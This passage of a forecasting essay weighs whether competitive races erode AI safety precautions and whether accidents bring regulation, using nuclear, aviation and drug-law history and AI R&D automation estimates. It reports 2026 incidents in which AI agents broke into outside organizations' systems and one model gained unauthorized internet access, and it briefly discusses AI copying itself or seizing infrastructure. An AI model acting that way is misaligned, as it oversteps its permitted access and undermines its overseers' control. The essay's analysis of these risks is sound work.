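or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams and both e and μ equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Each team has a 25 percent chance of winning with an AI that works. If both had taken full precautions, each would have had a 50 percent chance.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, a 2021 paper on sharing AI profits, notes that Armstrong and colleagues assume a disaster affects all the teams equally. Every team gets a payoff of 0, including the one that caused the disaster, yet the teams still take more risk than is good for them. Their calculations leave out harm to people outside the race, and counting it would make the outcome look worse.

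Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn more. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones cut corners and the strong ones mostly don't. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up, up to a maximum of 1. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
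|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk, as one would expect, but surprisingly, so does more knowledge. Two teams that know nothing choose full safety here. Once they can see each other's progress, a leader cuts corners if its rival is close behind. Large leads don't offset this added risk, because the teams were already fully safe without that knowledge.

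Both patterns have exceptions. When μ is 6, e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 percent, because the best of five teams is rarely weak. When μ and e are both low, making every team's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

### Who bears the harm, and whether restraint spreads

Later models change the assumptions about who is harmed when a developer skips precautions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who follow safety procedures use extra resources and move more slowly, but those who skip them bear the risk themselves. That gives a developer a reason to be careful even when its rivals are not.

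*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In its model, when the winner gains a sizable advantage and everyone shares the catastrophe, the players race however large the catastrophe is. As a simplified example, suppose two companies each expect the other to release a dangerous system soon, and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent whoever goes first. Making the catastrophe ten times worse doesn't change either company's choice, because waiting would leave the risk the same and let the other company take the prize.

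This reasoning fails if one company's restraint makes the other slow down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in a racer's own interest, because it makes opponents more likely to race and because people may overestimate what the winner gains. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues similarly argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

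The models disagree mainly about how rivals respond to one another and how much the winner gets. Mathematics can't settle either question.

### Bombs, missiles and airliners

American scientists began work on an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany, where chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, would build one first. In November 1944, Allied investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that the German program was far behind. In the race model, a team that learns it has such a lead takes full precautions, but the Manhattan Project did not slow down. Almost nobody left it except the physicist Joseph Rotblat. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory at Los Alamos, later testified that his staff never worked harder to speed things up than after Germany surrendered in May 1945. They tested the first bomb that July without warning people living downwind.

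American leaders still had reasons to build the atomic bomb after Germany dropped out of the race. They wanted to end the war with Japan, and some were already thinking about the Soviet Union. Fear of a German bomb explains the start of the Manhattan Project much better than the hurry at the end. By the same reasoning, evidence that Chinese AI companies had fallen far behind might not slow American ones.

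During the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, the United States overestimated the Soviet missile force. In August 1958, ten months after Sputnik, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later. By September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the country, the estimate had fallen to 10 to 25 launchers. Probably about four were in service. Meanwhile, the US Air Force had been building bases for its Atlas missile before it finished testing the missile, and accidents later destroyed several of the silos. The American buildup continued after the estimate fell, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

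Here ignorance made the race worse, which seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues. Their result is weak evidence about races in which people systematically overestimate the other side, because even the ignorant teams in their model know the true range of capabilities and so never imagine a rival who is far ahead.

Commercial aviation, by contrast, has become far safer even though airlines compete hard. The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett and his colleague Jan Reig Torra estimated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. When the United States stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, some people worried that airlines would save money on maintenance, but the accident rate kept falling. Much of the improvement came from regulation and better engines, so competition may not have helped,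 but it didn't stop flying from getting safer.

A crash kills the airline's own customers and crew, and the news spreads worldwide within hours. Being first also brings a limited advantage. The British company de Havilland put the first jet airliner, the Comet, into service in 1952. Two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954, and Boeing took most of the market with a jet that entered service in 1958.

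Competition between aircraft makers can still weaken precaution. When Airbus began selling a more efficient version of its A320, Boeing risked losing airlines that might then stay with Airbus for decades. Boeing hurried to update the 737 and left a new flight-control system out of the pilots' manuals. Two crashes of the 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

| Case | Prize for being first | Who bears the harm | How visible failure is |
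|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Very large | Mostly people outside the project | Hidden by secrecy |
| Missile gap | Thought to be very large | The public in both countries | Hidden until an accident or a war |
| Airlines | Small | Passengers, crew and the airline | Obvious within hours |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Large | Passengers and crew, then Boeing | Hidden until the crashes |

The three factors mostly vary together, so these cases can't show which of them matters most. The 737 MAX is the most useful comparison because Boeing cut corners even though it had much to lose from a crash. That suggests a company's own exposure to harm protects people less when the flaw is hard to see and the company fears a lasting loss of customers.

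AI developers in 2026 fall between the airlines and the bomb builders. Their customers can switch fairly easily, so a company that pauses can lose them quickly. In Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said that people were ready to change platforms when they saw something that worked better. A lead that rivals can erase within months is worth little, but it would be worth much more if AI let the leader pull away by speeding up its own research.

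AI failures are harder to see than plane crashes. Google's Gemini broke into the systems of three other companies in May, but the public learned of it only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

### What the developers did in 2026

In February, TIME magazine reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to the race model, in which a leader's precaution depends on how far ahead it is. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A forecaster who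 had only the model and the February policy would have expected little restraint for the rest of the year.

Several companies then slowed down anyway. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face. In September, one of its research models gained unauthorized internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. Training resumed on October 1 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026) after an 11-day pause (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). OpenAI also shelved the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. Shelving it probably cost more than the 11-day pause, because OpenAI had already paid to build the model.

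In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside each company, developers in democratic countries to agree on limits, and governments to seek a wider agreement that included China. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind expressed support, and Altman promised to let evaluators in too. According to the commentator Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump and the Chinese government rejected the idea.

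On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, for its next model from November to at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. If Anthropic's lead was three months, a six-week delay would equal about half of it, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of pausing only when far ahead.

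It is uncertain how far the delay sets Anthropic back. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller experiments continue and will make up some of the lost time. However, Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to security and safety. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. The public has no way to check this. Anthropic had also raised about $81 billion on the stock market eleven days earlier, which makes a short delay easier to afford.

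The same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they complain of making important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and say that the September pause had a "real competitive cost." They also published the company's progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, even though this information is valuable to competitors.

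The race model gives a reason to worry about that. If rivals learn from the figures that they are nearly level, each has more reason to cut corners. But OpenAI wants to know how careful its competitors are as well as how capable. The model doesn't address information about carefulness, because the teams in it can deduce one another's safety levels. In practice, a company that wrongly believes its rivals are reckless may cut corners to keep up with them, much as the Air Force did with missiles.

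In an interview published that same day, however, Kavukcuoglu said that Google DeepMind was speeding up, helped by AI that improves AI. Hassabis's support in September had evidently not slowed the company. The year's events therefore give some support to both sides of the dispute over whether restraint spreads. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators and joined its call for limits, while Google used the same months to catch up.

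Amodei thinks competition can also reward precaution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that when new employees chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies soon become more interested in the practice. This resembles the pressure on airlines, and it is plausible in an industry that competes fiercely for researchers. The pressure works only for practices that recruits can see and care about. The writer thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that candidates may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Amodei also says that the approach works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

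He still rejects a full stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, illustrates the reasoning with rough numbers. If a company thinks things have an 80 percent chance of going well when it leads and a 60 percent chance when someone else does, then by its own estimate, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. But every company can make this calculation while assuming that it is the careful one.

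### A new incentive or a bad summer?

After an embarrassing accident, a company may be careful for a while even if its competitive incentives haven't changed. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents involving its own models and ended within weeks. We would expect such pauses both from a company whose incentives had changed and from one waiting for bad publicity to pass, so they are weak evidence for either explanation. Anthropic's delay is somewhat better evidence of changed incentives because it came without a new incident, but it followed months of bad news about the industry, including break-ins by Anthropic's own models.

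Public statements are even weaker. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) raised the possibility of an agreed yearly limit on the growth of AI capabilities. Three years later, Amodei was still asking the industry to agree on limits.

A lasting change would require a difference in the prize, who bears the harm or how visible failures are. Evaluators inside the companies could make failures more visible, but thezvi reports that they have not received the full employee-like access they were promised, partly because the companies are protecting trade secrets. Shared standards would reduce what a careful company loses to a faster one. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes this as the purpose of OpenAI's proposal, but OpenAI's competitors would have to accept the standards and someone would have to check that they complied.

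The most informative test is whether a company stays careful when it is falling behind its competitors and nobody is watching closely. Such a test may come in January 2027. Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if its security is still not good enough, and Google may have released a better model by then. A forecaster could decide now to treat the change as lasting if at least two leading developers each delay a model by a month or more before the end of 2027, while a rival is ahead and without a recent incident of their own, and outside evaluators confirm that the delays were real. If a company instead cuts a delay short because a competitor has overtaken it, the forecaster should go back to expecting the race to weaken precaution.

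## Institutions: will harm from AI bring rules as past accidents did?

A company that won't slow down alone may accept a rule that also slows its rivals. Governments have often made such rules after an accident. People see a harm, learn who caused it, and demand protection. Lawmakers or an agency respond, and companies change how they work. If this mechanism also operates for AI, accidents could lead to some of the precaution that competition discourages. Examples that support this hope are easy to find because histories of regulation mostly cover the accidents that led to regulation.

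### Accidents that brought rules within a year

In September 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and nobody at the company had tested the mixture on animals. More than 100 people died, about a third of them children. No law required a safety test. Federal inspectors could seize the remaining bottles only because Massengill had mislabeled the product as an elixir, which meant a product containing alcohol.

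Congress had been arguing over a new food and drug bill since 1933. After the deaths, it added a requirement that manufacturers show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the bill in June 1938, eight months after the deaths became public. The accident therefore changed the content of the bill as well as getting it passed.

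Thalidomide, a sedative that a German company introduced in 1957, caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Few were American, because the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had refused to approve the drug without better evidence of its safety. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over their prices, and his bill was at risk of failing when the Washington Post reported Kelsey's story in July 1962. Congress then passed it unanimously, and President John F. Kennedy signed it in October.

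The 1962 law did not closely fit the harm thalidomide caused. Its best-known provision made companies prove that their drugs work, which would not have stopped thalidomide, an effective sedative. Other provisions fitted better, such as giving the FDA more control over tests on patients, since thalidomide's American distributor had sent samples to over 1,000 doctors. Most of Kefauver's measures against high prices, the original purpose of the bill, were dropped.

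On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. People in the area received a smaller average radiation dose than they would from a chest X-ray, but tens of thousands fled. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards. That December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose inspectors visit each plant every couple of years and report to the utility's chief executive. INPO's rating of a plant affects the plant's insurance premiums.

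Utilities cooperated because an accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. Sudden automatic shutdowns, a sign of poor operation, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules over the same period, so INPO deserves only part of the credit.

A valve of the same type had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, and the operators there had made a similar mistake. They recovered before the core was damaged. Few people heard about it, and the lesson never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

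### Lead and asbestos

American companies began selling leaded gasoline in 1923. In October 1924, five workers died of lead poisoning at a refinery in New Jersey, some of them after violent hallucinations. Newspapers covered the deaths, several cities banned the fuel, and its makers suspended sales. But a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good reason to prohibit leaded gasoline, though it asked for further study. Sales resumed in 1926, with better protection for the workers who handled the lead.

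Scientists warned in 1925 that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public, but the federal government did not order refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline until 1973, and the final ban on its use in ordinary cars took effect in 1996. The refinery deaths had an obvious cause, but exhaust did a little damage to millions of children, and no parent could tell whether lead was why their child struggled at school. The industry also paid for most of the research on the subject for decades.

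Even in the 1970s, health was only one of the motives for removing lead from gasoline. Lead also ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers needed to meet other pollution rules. After the phase-out began, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters in just over a decade.

Asbestos has a similar history. A British government study found in 1930 that about a quarter of the asbestos textile workers it examined had scarred lungs. Britain made factories control their dust soon afterwards, but did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. The cancers that asbestos causes usually appear decades after exposure.

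| Case | Harm or warning became public | Main response | Delay | Already under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfanilamide | October 1937 | Law, June 1938 | 8 months | Bill debated since 1933 |
| Thalidomide, in the US | July 1962 | Law, October 1962 | 3 months | Hearings since 1959 |
| Three Mile Island | March 1979 | Industry inspectors, December 1979 | 9 months | Federal regulator |
| Lead in exhaust | 1925 | Federal limits, 1973 | 48 years | Nothing comparable |

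Four cases can't show how often the mechanism works, but the history of lead is informative because one substance produced both a quick response and a slow one, even though the companies, the government and the decade were the same. The quick response was better protection at work, which dealt with the deaths that people could see and trace to their cause.

### Two attempts at a treaty

National rules do little about a developer in another country. In June 1946, the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control dangerous atomic activities everywhere, starting with the uranium mines. Its inspectors would have access to every country, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, wanted to keep its veto, and would not accept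 such intrusive inspection. The United Nations never adopted the plan, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

A milder plan might have failed too. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and the Soviet Union had nothing else to offset the American bomb. Each side would also have had to trust the other during the most dangerous stage, when one had given up its advantage and the other might still be cheating.

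Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, presented an easier problem. Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica. Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the hole, and agreed to halve production of the main CFCs. Later amendments ended production almost completely, and every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol.

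The protocol needed very little inspection because countries report their own production and scientists can check the total by measuring CFCs in the air. In 2018, they noticed that emissions of one CFC were rising. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. DuPont, the largest producer, expected to sell substitutes for CFCs, and a fund set up in 1990 helped poorer countries pay to switch. Every country stood to lose from a damaged ozone layer, and none expected CFCs to give it a military advantage.

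Advanced AI is closer to the bomb than to CFCs in most of these respects. A government that expects AI to decide future wars has no substitute for it. Outsiders can find a large data center, but they can't easily tell what its owner is training there. AI does resemble CFCs in that only a few companies make the most capable systems, and every country could suffer if those systems escaped control. That shared interest may be enough for an agreement to exchange warnings, which requires neither side to give anything up.

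### After the intrusions of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during an internal test its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reported that its models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. In September, Australians learned that in June an OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal of Medicare, their public health insurance program. According to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI says it learned of the intrusion only in August and found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

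Some rules that arrived at about the same time did not result from these incidents. On August 2, the European Commission gained powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*), but the EU had set that date two years earlier in its AI Act. Illinois's July AI law was also in progress before the intrusions became public. Axios reported that the US Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI companies began before OpenAI disclosed the intrusion at Hugging Face, although Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) presents the investigation as part of the pressure that followed the intrusions.

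The incidents seem to have affected how the EU used its new powers. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. In early November, the Office also asked how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. No court has decided how the AI Act applies to models still being tested. Some lawyers argue that it exempts them, but a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that it applies once a model leaves its test environment and affects the European market.

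#### Australia

Australia is the clearest example of harm leading toward new rules. In October, a parliamentary committee set up in August cited the Medicare intrusion when it urged the government to place independent experts inside AI companies (Xinhua, *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026). On November 10, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review it had ordered because of the intrusion. It plans a regulator that could penalize companies for refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications of the intrusion "minor" but said a similar failure elsewhere could be more serious.

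So far these are plans. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the review recommends that officials consider reporting requirements but creates no new duty. The government intends to introduce its bill in 2027.

#### The United States

Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's July disclosure. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. But the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to outside customers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Hugging Face intrusion began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to it. As with thalidomide, the accident drew attention to a bill that was poorly suited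 to it.

The FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and incident reports, grew out of a draft from June. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* how its Democratic co-author has been rewriting it to expand the reporting requirements. This resembles 1938, when lawmakers already had a bill and an accident changed what they put in it. Another proposal, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

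LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites a report that a bipartisan Senate bill was prompted more by an Anthropic researcher's resignation over safety than by the intrusions. The new AI safety caucus in the House, by contrast, named the July intrusion as a reason for forming. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, counts seven Republicans among its 26 founding members.

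President Trump preferred a voluntary agreement. On September 29, six companies signed a one-page accord promising internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a review by an independent committee of the board. The accord's content is better evidence than its timing that the intrusions influenced it, because the controls are meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unintended ways. On December 3, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first board review by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

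Like INPO, the accord relies on the industry, but it is much weaker. INPO's inspectors work for the industry as a whole, whereas each AI company will choose its own auditor. A poor INPO rating costs a utility money, and a federal regulator can close the plant. Baker Botts found no formal enforcement mechanism in the accord. AI companies also have less reason to police one another, since a rival's embarrassment may bring them customers.

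#### Washington and Beijing

In late September, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the two countries also planned to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*.

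After Trump and Xi Jinping met again in November, Bessent reported that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes that agreement. Trump said in the same week that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology. Exchanging warnings is useful, but the two countries have accepted neither limits nor inspection, so the channel is not a first version of the Baruch Plan or the Montreal Protocol.

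### Is there enough public demand?

By early December 2026, neither Congress nor the Australian parliament had passed a binding law in response to the intrusions. This is weak evidence that the mechanism has failed, because fewer than five months had gone by since July. The 1938 law passed eight months after the deaths, even though Congress had already spent four years on it before anyone died.

The American public appears to want rules. In a September poll reported in WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast. In an exit poll after the November elections, 56 percent said AI and data centers had at least a major influence on their choice of candidates for Congress. But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also reports that voters passed more than 40 local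 and state measures to restrict data centers. People who object to how much electricity data centers use may not care much about agents that break into computers, so the exit poll probably overstates the demand for safety rules.

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. To override a Trump veto, they would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans would have to join them. Kennedy and Roosevelt both wanted stronger drug laws, but a president who prefers self-policing could delay a response for two years, unless a worse accident changes his mind or his party's.

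### When nobody knows who did it

Past accidents brought quick rules when investigators could trace the harm to a product. The intrusions of 2026 could be traced this way mostly because developers examined their own records and told the public, though they were slow to do so. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that AI companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing and that the Commission has learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

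Harm would be harder to attribute if someone ran a freely available model on rented computers and erased the records. People may also blame AI for failures it did not cause. In November, during a period of public concern about AI attacks, computer problems halted air travel in the United States and disrupted banking. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) reports that a senior official attributed the problems to aging systems.

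Other harms from AI might resemble the harm from lead in exhaust more than that from a poisoned medicine. If AI gradually made it harder for young people to find a first job, or for readers to tell what was true, several other things could explain each person's difficulty. A forecaster should expect intrusions to bring rules sooner than gradual harms like these, even if the gradual harms turned out to be larger.

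Mandatory reporting could make attribution easier. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that reporting such breaches was up to them, and said they would welcome a law requiring it. Such a law would not help with incidents that a developer fails to notice.

### Slow laws and a fast technology

Diethylene glycol was as poisonous in June 1938 as in September 1937, so Congress could write a law about the problem it had seen. AI may change while lawmakers are still debating. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models partway through, and the Commission could not enforce those rules until August 2026.

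A detailed law can also go out of date. The Kill Switch Act would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million to train. If better methods let a developer train an equally capable system for $20 million, the law would not cover it. Lawmakers could instead give an agency the power to revise such thresholds and issue emergency orders. The agency could then respond to an accident in days, but it would need staff who understood the systems well enough to know when to act.

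Narayanan and Kapoor draw a different conclusion from the same uncertainty. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* recommends building institutions that can adapt to harms nobody foresaw. The law professor Paul Ohm, reviewing their work in Jotwell, takes them to mean that laws written now against superintelligence would address the wrong problems. That objection is reasonable for detailed rules about future systems, but it applies much less to incident reports and outside inspection, which help institutions find out what has gone wrong.

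### Accidents that leave no second chance

People can learn from an accident only if they survive it and can still control its cause. Inspectors in 1937 recovered nearly all of Massengill's unsold elixir, and the reactor building at Three Mile Island held in most of the radiation. People might be unable to recall an AI system that had copied itself widely or seized control of important infrastructure.

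Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year there is a 30 percent chance of a recoverable accident that leads to effective rules and a 2 percent chance of an unrecoverable one. If only one can happen in a given year, the chance that the unrecoverable accident comes first is 2 / (30 + 2), or about 6 percent. Suppose developers get better at preventing or hiding recoverable accidents, so the 30 percent falls to 10 while the 2 percent stays the same. The chance that the unrecoverable accident comes first rises to 2 / (10 + 2), or about 17 percent. Fewer visible accidents would therefore be good news only if the chance of an unrecoverable one had also fallen.

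Societies sometimes act before the worst harm occurs. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol because scientists had measured a hole in the ozone layer, without waiting for a rise in skin cancer. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse was also a warning, but hardly anyone outside the industry knew about it. The Medicare intrusion did so little damage that OpenAI missed it for weeks, and Australia began planning a regulator only after the company told the government.

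## When a technology speeds its own development: a worked forecast

AI that can write code and run experiments may help build its successor and help firms reorganize. This feedback is the strongest reason to doubt that past delays apply to AI. A causal diagram would show it as arrows from the technology back to its own research and adoption. If these effects are strong, a forecaster who knew the history of electricity perfectly could still be wrong about AI by decades.

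But most technologies have helped to improve themselves a little, so a forecast has to consider how strong the arrows are.

### Steam engines and chip design

In 1712, Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine to pump water out of a coal mine in the English Midlands. The engine burned coal, and draining mines let miners reach more coal, which could fuel more engines. This loop supplied fuel but no ideas for a better design, and the engine improved little for about sixty years. In the 1770s, John Smeaton and James Watt built engines that needed far less coal for the same work.

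Computers are a closer precedent. Engineers drew much of the layout of Intel's first microprocessor by hand in 1970, when a chip had a few thousand transistors. Modern chips have tens of billions, and nobody could lay them out without software that runs on earlier chips. Engineers therefore use each generation of chips to help design the next.

Even so, progress in chips did not speed up. The number of transistors on a chip continued to double about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that each doubling had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found the same pattern in farming and medicine. Across the American economy, the output of ideas per researcher had halved about every 13 years.

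Design software surely helped the chip industry, which might otherwise have needed even more researchers, but it didn't help enough to offset the growing difficulty of the work. The software handled layout and checking while people decided what to build, whereas advanced AI could do all of that work. The history of chips is therefore good evidence that a feedback loop can exist without causing acceleration, but weaker evidence about a loop that includes nearly all of the research.

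### How strong the feedback would have to be

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate how strong the loop has to be for acceleration to sustain itself. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps getting faster even when the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stay fixed. This condition is stricter than requiring AI to help with research, or even to automate it fully, because fully automated research could still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than the systems improved.

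Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

Algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power a developer needs to train a model to a given level, has roughly tripled each year, and so have the inputs to research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the return to research at 1, which means that research effort has to double with each doubling of efficiency to keep progress steady. Bloom and colleagues found the same problem in chips.

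The forecast uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, to measure capability. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points are enough to double research effort, which is roughly 15 percent more effort per point. For comparison, the model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

The measured gain appears to be smaller. Anthropic's staff estimated in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. Early in 2025, when models scored about 16 points lower, studies had not clearly shown any benefit. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, it grew about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this rate is probably too high, because people overestimate how much AI helps them and because staff time is only one input to research.

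The 9 percent is an average, but acceleration depends on the gain from the next point. If the entire fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the gain would be about 19 percent per point, above the threshold. If the true gain was only twofold over all 16 points, it would be about 4 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. Two of them work at METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration very loose and says the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress is the most uncertain link.

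The loop could also start strongly and then weaken. Suppose AI is good at making code run faster on a chip, and current code runs at half the chip's theoretical maximum speed. AI can at most double that speed, and any further progress has to come from something else. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps people pick apples but reaches only the low-hanging ones. Such an agent would produce a burst of progress and then leave the harder problems to people, unless the next model could solve some of those too.

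### Evidence from inside the companies

Anthropic has published the most data on how much AI contributes to its own development. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude "leads" 26 percent of this work, up from almost nothing at the start of 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. The company based its figures on internal records such as Slack messages. It acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

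How much Claude speeds up research depends on more than its share of the work. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and the other 74 percent took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. It could go much faster if Claude also sped up the rest, and Anthropic says that AI at least collaborates on about 90 percent of the work.

OpenAI's figures also measure use. Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduces a company chart showing that the median researcher's spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. Researchers would be unlikely to use so much AI if it were useless to them, but the chart does not show how many more discoveries they made.

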